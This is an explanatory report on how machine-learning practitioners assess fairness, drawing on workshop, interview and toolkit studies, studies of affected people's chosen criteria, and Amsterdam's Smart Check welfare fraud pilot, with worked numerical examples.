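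Several workshop teams considered collecting data from their own companies' employees. This would avoid some customer privacy problems, but one participant realised that it would include only people "who type like us, talk like us". A company could then find no difference between groups of its staff and release a product that worked badly for many users. Another team pointed out that its employees' data would be mostly in English, although the product was also meant for speakers of other languages.

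Privacy rules are an obstacle, and they exist to protect the same people that a fairness assessment is meant to help. But teams also lack data because nobody has planned or paid for it. One manager in the workshops said the team had no budget for gathering or labelling data for extra tests. In the 2019 survey, 65% of respondents said their teams had some control over which data they collected or selected. Only 58% of those respondents said they considered fairness when doing so.

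### When someone else decides

In one workshop, the obstacle was a disagreement about what the product was for. The team had built a fraud detection system for companies that run money transfer services. The stakeholders were the customers whose transfers it might wrongly flag, the companies, and local government auditors who check the transfers. The people responsible for detecting fraud wanted the model to be as strict as possible and a metric that reflected this. The business side didn't want it to classify almost every client as a fraudster. A team member said that the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight".

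The team got the two sides to meet and told them to find a solution. The team eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view", and its technical manager said that the customer, meaning the companies running the transfer services, defines the best metric. This agreement covered only the system's overall performance, so when the workshop turned to fairness, the team couldn't choose a metric without consulting both sides again.

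The people whose transfers might be blocked had no part in the decision. The commercial view may have suited them on average, since a less strict model flags fewer honest people. But the remaining mistakes could still fall mostly on one group, such as migrants who often send money abroad. Even with perfect data and a complete knowledge of fairness metrics, the team would have needed someone else's approval to choose.

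Commercial considerations also affected which groups the teams planned to compare. Each team listed far more people who might be affected than a single evaluation could cover, and then had to set priorities. Madaio and colleagues found that this caused more argument than any other part of the workshops. They describe several ways in which teams tried to decide:

- how serious the harm seemed to be
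- how easy it would be to get data or fix the problem
- how much bad publicity the company might get
- how important a group was to the business

Many teams had to guess how serious a harm was because they had no regular way of asking people about their experiences, though seriousness sounds like the fairest basis for setting priorities. Some also wanted to multiply the harm by the number of people affected, which tends to put large groups ahead of small ones that may be treated much worse. Prioritising the problems that are easiest to fix could mean starting with speakers of British English, whose problems one team had fixed quickly, even though they are unlikely to get especially poor results. Prioritising problems that could attract publicity favours people who can make a complaint go viral.

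The last approach is to follow the company's sales plans. Several teams worked at companies that sorted languages and countries into tiers by business opportunity and released products in the top tier first. One manager worried that speakers of a third-tier language would fall further behind if they got a productivity tool two years after everyone else. Testing could follow the same order, leaving the groups a team knows least about until the end.

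Some participants wanted their company to give every team a standard list of groups to consider. This would save work and perhaps, as the researchers suggest, relieve teams of responsibility for choosing the groups. But a company that ranks its markets by profit might also rank groups by profit when it makes the list.

Teams also needed money and time, and often had to prove there was a problem to get them. Several described a vicious cycle in which managers wanted evidence of unequal performance before they would pay for the evaluation that would provide it. A team can break the cycle by waiting for complaints, but by then the product has already harmed someone.

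In the 2019 survey, only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said it gave fairness none at all. Boufaied and colleagues' participants also reported that deadlines, missing features and the model's performance often came before fairness.

A company's fairness specialists may lack the power to change this. All 11 recommender practitioners said their company had a fairness team, but it typically got involved only after testing with real users had begun. Most of the practitioners could decide whether to act on the team's advice. One would normally remove a single feature if the team asked, but a request that took a lot of work would need "another broader discussion". Legal teams had more influence, because they had to approve requests for data before the work began.

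Even specialists lower their aims under these conditions. Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 academic and industry experts on fairness in machine learning for *Pragmatic Fairness*. They examined three constraints on assessments in companies: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win colleagues' support. These constraints led people to "satisfice", or settle for a satisfactory assessment instead of an ideal one. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), a dissertation that includes the same interviews, takes the term from Herbert Simon, who used it for decisions made with limited time, information and mental capacity.

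Satisficing can be sensible. A team that can compare only three groups this month will learn more than one that waits until it can compare thirty. Satisficing becomes a problem if the team later reports that the product is fair and doesn't mention the 27 groups it didn't compare.

### Can a team separate values from measurement?

One response to disputes like the one over fraud is to discuss what a system should do separately from what it actually does, as Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), a team at Facebook, recommend in *Fairness On The Ground*. How a product should balance different people's interests is a question about values, but once a team has chosen a balance, it can use data to check whether the product achieves it.

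Fairness concerns can be sorted into three levels. At the product level, a company asks whether its goals are fair. At the policy level, it asks whether its rules are fair, such as whether a ban on certain behaviour accounts for the experiences of different groups. At the implementation level, it asks whether its models and human reviewers apply those rules equally well to everyone. The company can then send each problem to the people who can fix it. If a model passes every test and people still find the product unfair, the company should look at its rules and goals.

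Suppose a website removes posts that a model scores above some cutoff. An assessor can see how the site balances its mistakes by looking at posts that score at the cutoff. If half of group A's posts there break the rules, the site is removing one acceptable post for each bad one. If only 30% of group B's do, it is removing seven acceptable posts for every three bad ones, and is therefore stricter with group B. Bakalar and colleagues call this measure "prevalence at the threshold". It shows how the system treats each group, but the company still has to decide whether the system should treat them that way.

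Madaio and colleagues quote this proposal and reply that the two kinds of question are hard to separate, because organisations shape how practitioners work. Their study gives some support to this. The fraud team's choice of metric looked technical, but it also determined whose interests would come first, and a paying customer made that choice.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Bakalar and colleagues accept that the levels are "deeply intertwined" and argue only that it helps to consider them separately. The fraud team could have written down what each metric would mean for the transfer companies, the auditors and the people sending money, which would have shown everyone that the team was choosing between these groups. But this wouldn't have given the people sending money any say in the choice. Bakalar and colleagues do want companies to consult people with experience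 of the harm in question. They leave a detailed discussion of how to do this in a large organisation to future work, and the teams Madaio and colleagues studied had trouble doing it.

Practitioners also struggle to keep values out of the measurements. An assessor who compares groups at the cutoff has to choose which groups to compare, and teams may choose based on publicity or profit. Someone also has to decide which posts really break the rules. Bakalar and colleagues describe a way to check human reviewers' labels for bias when there is a trustworthy record to compare them with, but they don't address whether the label is the right thing to measure. For the care management algorithm, the choice between measuring costs and measuring health determined whether the system looked fair.

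Neither paper tests which view is right. Bakalar and colleagues describe their own company's approach and don't show that it led to better decisions. Madaio and colleagues didn't study what happens when a team tries to separate the questions. For now, separating them seems useful for making choices visible, but it can't ensure that the right people make those choices.

### Which obstacle matters most?

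A team may get stuck because it doesn't know enough, lacks data, lacks the authority to act, or has to serve people who want different things. Each obstacle calls for a different remedy. Training could correct the belief that 80% accuracy makes a model fair, but it wouldn't have settled the fraud dispute. A team that needs more essays to score could pay for them, but more money wouldn't help the search team work out what a fair page of results looks like.

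The 2019 survey gives little evidence about which of these obstacles is most important. Respondents mainly rated how useful various tools and other kinds of support would be, and for nearly all of these, between half and three quarters of those asked chose very or extremely useful. The figure was 62% for help with choosing groups, 70% for assessing fairness without individual demographic data and 71% for predicting the side effects of a fix. Differences this small, among volunteers who were answering about different products, are not enough to rank the obstacles. The researchers also based the answer options on the interviews, so the survey was unlikely to reveal an obstacle that the interviewees had overlooked.

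The workshops are more informative because they removed some of the obstacles by giving each team three set-aside hours, a list of the decisions it needed to make and a researcher to guide it. The teams still disagreed about metrics, lacked an approved way to collect data or needed someone else's permission. None of them continued the discussion between sessions, which suggests they would have struggled to find time for it without the researchers. A lack of authority, including control over time and money, is therefore the best-supported explanation for why motivated teams get stuck. It also helps explain some of the missing data and knowledge, because someone with a budget could pay for a better test set or for advice from people who speak the language.

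How the researchers recruited participants may have influenced this result. People who volunteer for a study of fairness tend to know something about it already, so the obstacles they report are mostly ones that knowledge can't remove. Managers who don't care about fairness are less likely to let their teams take part. Three of the ten teams declined to join the workshops, and a member of one said such an evaluation does nothing for someone trying to increase market share.

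When Boufaied and colleagues recruited people without mentioning fairness, they found much more basic misunderstandings. A lack of knowledge may be the most common obstacle among practitioners in general, even if it isn't what holds back those already trying to assess fairness. It is easy to miss, since people who equate fairness with accuracy won't report any difficulty. But the evidence comes from only 26 interviews, mostly with people early in their careers, and the researchers didn't examine any of the participants' assessments.

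Conflicting aims are harder to judge. The fraud dispute is a clear example, but it comes from one team's account. The recommender practitioners often had to choose between the interests of buyers and sellers, or of viewers and video creators, and one complained that there was no standard procedure for doing so. Some of their difficulties came only from a lack of time, since they had several compatible fairness goals and couldn't work on all of them at once.

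The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it might seem, because some of the same researchers worked on several of them. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach worked on both the 2019 study and the workshop study, and Michael Madaio, who led the workshop study, also worked on *Pragmatic Fairness*. Most of the evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts of their work. Even in the workshops, the teams only planned their evaluations, so the researchers couldn't see whether the plans would have answered the questions people were worried about.

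## What do practitioners do when they are given a fairness toolkit?

Developers create fairness toolkits to make assessments easier. Deng and colleagues watched practitioners try to use two of the best known, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Both are free, can calculate a metric with a few lines of code, and include methods for reducing the gaps between groups.

### What the practitioner has to supply

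A practitioner needs several things ready before the code will run. For the tutoring model, they might be these:

| Input | In the tutoring case | Decision already made |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, or labels | Whether each student failed | What stands for need |
| The model's predictions | Whether the model expects each student to fail | What to predict, and where to put the cutoff |
| A group column | Each student's sex | Which groups to compare |
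| A metric | The share of each group selected | What counts as fair |

The toolkit then calculates the metric for each group and the gap between the groups. The calculation is the same whether or not failing grades measure need well.

In AI Fairness 360, the practitioner also has to say which outcome is favourable, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a model predicts that 40 of 100 students in group A and 20 of 100 in group B will fail, and the school gives tutoring to everyone it expects to fail. The parent asked about tutoring places, so the favourable outcome is a prediction of failure. Only 20% of group B get that prediction, compared with 40% of group A, so group B is at a disadvantage. Most people would choose passing as the favourable outcome instead. The code would still run, but group A would seem to be at a disadvantage, because 60% of its students are predicted to pass, compared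 with 80% of group B.

Some methods for reducing gaps change the training data, some constrain the learning algorithm, and others adjust the predictions afterwards, for instance by giving each group its own cutoff. These methods depend on the same earlier decisions, so a practitioner who has chosen a poor proxy for need may equalise the wrong thing.

### Changing the task to suit the software

Deng and colleagues interviewed eleven industry practitioners who were new to fairness toolkits. The participants used the Portuguese student records to build a model to help a school allocate tutoring, then thought aloud as they explored the two toolkits. The researchers also surveyed 56 people online.

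Seven participants had treated the task as regression, which means predicting a number, such as a final grade. Five of them switched to classification, where a model sorts people into categories such as pass and fail, because the toolkits supported it better. Only two participants objected to this kind of reframing.

The switch can hide a problem that matters to the school. Suppose the pass mark is 10, and the model is accurate for group A but predicts grades two points too high for group B.

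| | Student in group A | Student in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual grade | 6 | 5 |
| Predicted grade | 6 | 7 |
| Actual result | Fail | Fail |
| Predicted result | Fail | Fail |

A classification metric shows no errors, because the model correctly predicts that both students will fail. But if the school gives its one remaining place to the student with the lowest predicted grade, it will choose the student from group A, who is doing better. A practitioner who compared the errors in predicted grades would see the two-point difference.

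The five participants had settled on a task and then dropped it, which is the study's clearest evidence that toolkits can change how people formulate a problem. Unlike the CarCorp team, which changed its target because it lacked data, these participants had the grades they needed and changed the task to fit the available functions.

Many participants also copied the toolkits' example code. Examples help beginners, but each one contains someone else's choice of groups and metric, and perhaps a threshold such as the 80% from hiring guidelines. A practitioner in a hurry can change only the column names. If the example is about lending, where approval is the good outcome, the copied code may also treat the wrong outcome as the good one in the practitioner's own task.

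### Why removing a column doesn't remove its influence

Nine of the eleven participants regarded sex as a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to fix bias by removing or ignoring sensitive features. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness: a model is fair if it makes decisions without explicitly using a sensitive attribute. *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering* (Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues, 2023) includes it in a summary of published fairness definitions.

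The approach is weak because other columns often contain some of the same information. Suppose a school has 100 boys and 100 girls who need tutoring equally often. Teachers referred half the boys for tutoring but only a fifth of the girls. The school trains a model to predict referrals, and its records also show whether each student takes technical drawing or music.

| | Technical drawing | Music |
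|---|---|---|
| Boys | 80 (40 referred) | 20 (10 referred) |
| Girls | 20 (4 referred) | 80 (16 referred) |
| Everyone | 100 (44 referred) | 100 (26 referred) |

If the model can use sex, it will score every boy at 50% and every girl at 20%, and the school will give all 100 places to boys. If someone deletes the sex column, the model can use only the subject, and will score drawing students at 44% and music students at 26%. The 100 places then go to the drawing students, who are 80 boys and 20 girls. Deleting the column helps, but a boy is still four times as likely as a girl to get a place.

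If the school knows each student's sex, it can do better with reweighting, a common method that makes some past cases count for more than others in training. Teachers referred 70 of the 200 students, or 35%, so if sex had made no difference they would have referred about 35 boys and 35 girls. The school can therefore count each of the 50 referred boys as 0.7 of a student (35/50) and each of the 20 referred girls as 1.75 (35/20). For students who were not referred, the same method gives 1.3 for each boy and about 0.81 for each girl. The weighted referral rate is then 35% in both subjects, so the training data no longer lead the model to favor students who take drawing.

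This correction is right only because boys and girls in the example need help equally often, which the records of referrals don't show.

Deleting the sex column from the records altogether would also prevent anyone from calculating that 80% of boys and 20% of girls got places. The school can avoid this by leaving sex out of the model's inputs but keeping it in the records for the assessment. A model can still be badly unfair without using a sensitive attribute, as the care management algorithm was even though it didn't use race.

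Practitioners may have other reasons to avoid using group membership. Separate cutoffs for each group can amount to direct discrimination. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed someone who worried about how the public would react if a company admitted to altering a model's outputs to make them fairer. Another participant reconsidered unawareness after an interviewer mentioned proxies, and realised that protecting some variables "doesn't mean that you have removed completely that bias".

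Toolkits probably didn't cause the seven participants to take this approach, since anyone can delete a column without a toolkit. But having two toolkits to explore didn't reliably lead them to a better approach.

### What better design could fix

Earlier research had concentrated on what toolkits lacked. *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee and Singh, 2021) compared six toolkits with practitioners' needs, using a focus group, interviews and a survey. Practitioners needed a lot of time to learn the toolkits and got little guidance on choosing a metric. They also had trouble adapting the toolkits to their own projects and connecting them to existing systems. Some results gave too much information, while others were oversimplified. The toolkits covered only part of model development. Lee and Singh warned that a badly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence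 in flawed algorithms".

*Towards Fairness in Practice* (Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2021) asked 20 practitioners to use fairness toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced their decisions, although the researchers thought the results needed to be presented much better. As Deng and colleagues point out, the participants reviewed results that the researchers had already prepared, so the study shows how people respond to a finished assessment. Participants in Deng and colleagues' own study had to formulate the problem themselves.

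These studies broadly agree that practitioners need more than code, but they are not fully independent. Lee and Singh worked on Deng and colleagues' study, as did Kenneth Holstein, who led the 2019 study of technology companies.

Developers could fix some of these problems with clearer instructions and more flexible software. *From Literature to Practice* (2024) evaluated 41 fairness testing tools and found that most had serious weaknesses in ease of use, documentation or configuration. Newer software can also catch some technical mismatches. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for language models that checks whether its components are compatible before running them. A similar check could stop someone from applying a classification metric to predicted grades, but it couldn't show that a failing grade is a poor measure of need.

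### How the choice of metrics on screen affects decisions

The choice of which metrics to display may affect practitioners' decisions as much as the numbers do. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners to choose one of three models for flagging toxic comments (those that demean people) on a new social media platform. One model was a standard classifier. Another was trained for individual fairness, so that changing "gay" to "white" in a sentence should not change the result. The third was trained for group fairness, so that its accuracy would be similar for comments mentioning different groups.

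Participants chose a model four times. They first saw overall accuracy, then accuracy for comments that mentioned particular groups, and then a few sentences in which the researchers swapped one identity word for another. Finally, they ran ten tests, using the researchers' examples or their own.

| What participants had just seen | Chose the standard model | Chose the individual fairness model | Chose the group fairness model |
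|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy by group | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Sentences with one word changed | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Results of their ten tests | 9 | 11 | 4 |

In each of the first three rounds, participants most often chose the model trained for whatever the screen emphasised. Half of them chose the group fairness model in one round and only one person did in the next, yet the two fairness models scored almost the same on the full set of measurements. The average gap between balanced accuracy for minority groups and balanced accuracy overall was 4.5 percentage points for the individual fairness model and 4.6 for the group fairness model. When the identity word in a comment was changed, the individual fairness model kept the same classification for 74% of comments and the group fairness model for 72%. The differences may have been larger in the examples that participants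 saw.

The standard model was less fair on both measures. Among comments containing "african", "african american" or "black", it caught 94% of the toxic ones but wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless ones. Ten participants still preferred it after seeing accuracy by group, because they wanted to catch toxic comments about minorities. Some may have found that many wrongly flagged comments acceptable, and others may not have noticed how many there were.

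All the participants saw the screens in the same order, so they had more information each time they chose. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that a further experiment would have to account for the order to show whether a particular view changes people's conclusions. Still, a practitioner who calculates the first metric in a toolkit's example may be in much the same position as someone who saw only one of these screens.

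When participants could invent their own tests, many stayed close to the examples. In 54 of 97 custom tests on single sentences, they kept a sentence the researchers had written and changed only the identity words. Some said they had trouble thinking of groups or sentences, and participants generally found the ready-made examples more helpful. The copied code in Deng and colleagues' study may partly reflect the same difficulty, since an example gives people a starting point when they don't know what to test.

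An experiment with people outside the profession suggests that finding a gap between groups is much easier once someone else has set up the comparison. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing how fairly an algorithm recommended jobs. The researchers had made up records for 10,000 candidates, built biases into them, and selected seven attributes and four metrics. Most participants identified the most disadvantaged group.

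The participants didn't necessarily understand the metrics. The median score on a test of understanding was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. People who were already familiar with such material felt they understood the dashboard better, but their confidence didn't match their test scores. This result may not apply to practitioners, who usually know more statistics. But it shows that someone can read a fairness result correctly without knowing what it measures.

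### Is an hour with an unfamiliar dataset a fair test?

Deng and colleagues may have made practitioners look worse than they are. Their participants had about an hour to work with unfamiliar software and records from schools they knew nothing about. They couldn't ask a teacher what "need" meant, and no student would lose a place if they got it wrong. They recognised the limits of their knowledge and wanted help from subject experts. With a few weeks and a real client, some might have gone back to predicting grades or kept the sex column for their assessment.

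But some participants said they worked in much the same way under deadlines at their own jobs. In the survey, 14 of 24 respondents also described time pressure. These are self-reports, not observations of their work, but few people would try to look good by saying they cut corners on fairness.

Balayn and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much experience helps. They gave 30 practitioners the task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty had used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 before. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness methods, so they did this task without a toolkit, followed a tutorial on one, and then did a second task, predicting who would use a lot of medical services.

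The tutorial seemed to help. The newcomers hadn't thought about fairness on their own during the first task, but in the second they discussed unfair outputs and weighed metrics against each other, though sometimes superficially. However, the interviewers had also been asking them about possible harms, and one participant credited the discussion more than the toolkit. So the study can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of talking to someone who knew the subject.

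Some participants used the toolkits uncritically, either calculating every available metric without considering what it meant or declaring a model satisfactory once an arbitrarily chosen metric reached a certain value. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with four of the nine people with more experience and two of the eleven with the most. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that uncritical use is rarer among experienced practitioners but still occurs, and that a study of newcomers will overstate how common it is among practitioners in general.

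How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter, as did how long they had worked on it. Half of those who had learned about metrics mainly through code looked at every metric without considering what it meant. All ten who had talked about fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other fields judged the metrics by the case at hand. People who seek out such conversations may be more thoughtful to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the conversations made the difference.

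Regular use of fairness toolkits may not lead to more careful use. In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed software practitioners and found that the main factors associated with their intention to use the toolkits were habit and an expectation that the toolkits would work well. A practitioner can have both without reconsidering the original question, and could easily make a habit of running the same copied example on every project.

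The short session therefore explains some of Deng and colleagues' findings better than others. Participants with more time might have copied less code, and a short conversation about proxies could have changed their minds about deleting columns. The switch from regression to classification is harder to attribute to the short session, because a practitioner who spent a month with the same toolkits would still find better support for classification. To keep the regression task, they would need either the skill to write the missing functions or a reason to think the task was worth the effort.

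## Do affected people ask the question that practitioners measure?

Practitioners usually choose groups, metrics and thresholds without hearing from the people their systems affect. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave the same decisions to 30 people with no training or work experience in AI to see what affected people would choose.

The participants assessed a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, trained on a widely used German dataset of 1,000 records. Each record has 20 features, or pieces of information, about an applicant. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a purpose-built program. They picked the features that mattered for fairness, ranked them and matched each one with a metric. They could use any of eight metrics that the program explained in plain language, or make up their own. For each pair, they also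 set the most unfairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%.

### What people chose for a credit model

Researchers who use this dataset usually check age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Luo and colleagues analysed the choices of 26 participants, who picked six features on average. Together, the participants picked every feature except the loan amount. Gender and foreign worker status were the most popular, with 21 participants each, and 20 picked age. But 15 picked whether the applicant had a telephone, which one of them called "just nonsense" as a reason to judge anyone. A practitioner who compares only the groups that discrimination law protects would not compare applicants with and without telephones.

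The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric. The most common metric, with 31 pairs, was counterfactual fairness, which measures whether a decision would change if one fact about the person were different. Metrics that participants made up, mostly by combining existing ones, came next with 28. Six participants used the same metric throughout, and the other 20 used two to four.

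No participant chose selection-rate parity, although it is among the most common metrics in published research and New York's hiring law requires a version of it. They may have disliked it because it ignores whether people can repay a loan. However, Luo and colleagues based their account of expert practice on earlier literature. They didn't give experts the same program and two hours to think, so some of the difference may come from the task.

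Participants set strict thresholds. Those who applied equalized odds to foreign workers accepted a gap of 3.2% on average, and those who applied counterfactual fairness to age accepted 6%. Luo and colleagues contrast this with the 10% or 20% that experts often allow, but acknowledge that thresholds for different metrics may not be comparable. A 6% threshold for counterfactual fairness allows the model's rating to change for six people in a hundred when only their age changes, which the four-fifths rule doesn't measure. A strict threshold is also hard to check in a small group. And because the program didn't rebuild the model to meet anyone's thresholds, participants couldn't see what they would give up by choosing a strict one.

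### Rules about what a model may consider

Luo and colleagues excluded four of the 30 participants from the analysis because those four didn't assess outcomes. These participants thought a fair bank would judge everyone on their ability to repay, so they picked the features the model ought to use. The researchers also set aside some answers from three others, who wanted features such as gender kept out of the model. The exclusions made sense in a study of outcomes, but nearly a quarter of the people recruited had a concern the study wasn't designed to measure.

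Most of the same team then built a program that could handle such concerns. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people what fairness meant to them, using the same credit data, and helped them turn their answers into criteria a computer could check. If the program couldn't express an idea, a researcher wrote the code during the session. The participants produced 47 criteria.

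| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | Creditworthy people in unskilled jobs are as likely to get a good rating as other creditworthy people |
| Existing metrics combined | 8 | Changing a person's gender doesn't change the rating, and men and women get good ratings at the same rate |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | The model rates few creditworthy people as bad risks |
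| A rule about the information used | 18 | Savings and credit history count, and gender and age don't |

Two thirds of the participants wrote at least one rule about the information used, and ten of these 18 rules excluded certain features from the model, an approach called fairness through unawareness. The popularity of counterfactual fairness in the first study may partly reflect the same idea. The program changed one feature and held the others constant, so a model without gender as an input would always pass, even if it used another feature in a way that disadvantaged women.

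These participants weren't necessarily making a technical mistake. A woman might object to a bank considering her gender regardless of the effect, just as she might object to an interviewer asking whether she plans to have children, even if she gets the job. Showing her equal error rates wouldn't address that objection. But if she is worried that the bank will refuse women more often, removing gender may not solve the problem. The practitioner would have to ask her which concern she has.

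In the second study, two participants combined selection-rate parity with counterfactual fairness in three of their criteria, so its absence from the first study doesn't show that people generally reject it. Confusion doesn't seem to explain the participants' choices either. They averaged 89 out of 100 on a test of fairness concepts, although each had a researcher on hand to explain things.

### Four parties to a job recommendation

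A recruitment system has to serve more parties than a loan model, which mainly involves a bank and its applicants. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) studied a system at Jobindex, the owner of Denmark's largest job portal. The system suggests candidates from a database of more than 160,000 CVs, and recruiters decide whom to contact. Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 people: 10 recruiters, 16 other Jobindex employees, 9 job seekers and representatives of 5 hiring companies.

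When the interviewers asked what fairness meant, most people talked about individuals, saying that anyone with the right qualifications should have the same chance. Their attention shifted to groups when they imagined judging a list of 20 recommended candidates. Several wanted to compare the list with the pool of qualified people. For instance, if five of 25 qualified candidates were women, about one in five of the people contacted should be a woman.

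Kaya and Bogers matched this idea to conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates only among people who meet some condition, in this case being qualified. They also found metrics for other concerns, such as how high each group appears in the ranking and whether small companies get as many candidates as large ones. They have not yet calculated these metrics from the agency's data.

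The main metric depends on who counts as qualified. Suppose 20 men and 12 women could do a job, but the employer asks for ten years of unbroken experience, which rules out seven of the women but none of the men. Contacting one woman for every four men would then satisfy the metric. Kaya and Bogers warn that a condition like this can carry past disadvantages into the assessment, and they leave open who should decide what makes someone qualified. Their interviewees disagreed about whether personality should matter. One sales employee counted fitting in with a company's culture as a qualification, while two job seekers wanted recruiters to ignore personality.

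Some of the job seekers' requests never became metrics. Three of the nine said that fairness included getting feedback from companies, and another wanted advertisements clear enough to show whether a job was worth applying for. The agency could act on both requests without comparing any groups. Job seekers may have had less influence on the list of metrics than the agency did, since 26 of the interviewees worked there, as does Kaya.

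### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair fraud model

In Amsterdam, people on benefits had a chance to comment on Smart Check, a system that would affect them. The city began designing it in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and they find nothing wrong with more than half of the applications they investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

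Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. Over six years, the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud. The scandal, which involved a risk-profiling algorithm, led the government to resign in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city consulted academics, privacy officials and the firm Deloitte. The city's model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

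The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city admitted that its staff's labels were open to interpretation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

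The city defined bias as a difference between groups in "false positive share", the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and other measures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
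| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flags (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who don't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of those flagged who don't need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But an applicant who has done nothing wrong would probably want to know the third figure in the table, the false positive rate, which was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants. The two measures differ because the city's measure is a share of everyone in the group, including people whose applications need investigating. The figures imply that those people made up about 60% of the non-Dutch group and 47% of the Dutch group. Even if the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to match the Dutch share of 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants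 who didn't need investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. On the last measure in the table, Dutch applicants were worse off.

The first model, too, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they tended to make the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

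To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data to weaken the link between having a non-Western nationality and needing investigation. This almost closed the gap on the city's measure, but it widened the gap on the last measure in the table and a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city didn't notice the effect on parents because it hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

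### What happened in the live pilot

The city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at finding applications to investigate. The entry still lists these advantages, though it now marks the system as out of use.

The model assessed nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to the journalists, it led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The bias also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

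Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the cutoff for flagging people too low, probably because problem cases were so common in the training data. Raising the cutoff would have been easy, but nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to a summary on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had no side-by-side comparison to settle the question.

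The project's manager wanted about another year to improve the model. But the team could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What the recipients' representatives objected to

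In autumn 2021, the city had presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent people on welfare. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that "we wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to leave out those that could cause bias, including age.

The council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city first measured the model's bias two months later, so the council cannot have been reacting to a measured disparity.

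Van der Vliet told the reporters that the council opposed the system partly because it might discriminate. But the council asked the city to stop the project rather than fix it, and the project's manager doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it. This suggests that the council mainly objected to the system's existence, though nobody can be sure because the city never had an unbiased version to offer.

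### When simplifying the problem removes the question

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that some attempts at fairness fail because of abstraction. In computer science, this means describing a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and ignoring the rest. Abstraction lets programmers reuse the same code for loans, hiring and bail. But Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, so someone who examines only the model leaves out much of what makes a decision fair or unfair.

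They describe five "traps" that can follow. The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a tool recommends release before trial for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges overrule it for five of those 60 in one group and 20 in the other, the equal recommendations lead to 55 releases in the first group and 40 in the second.

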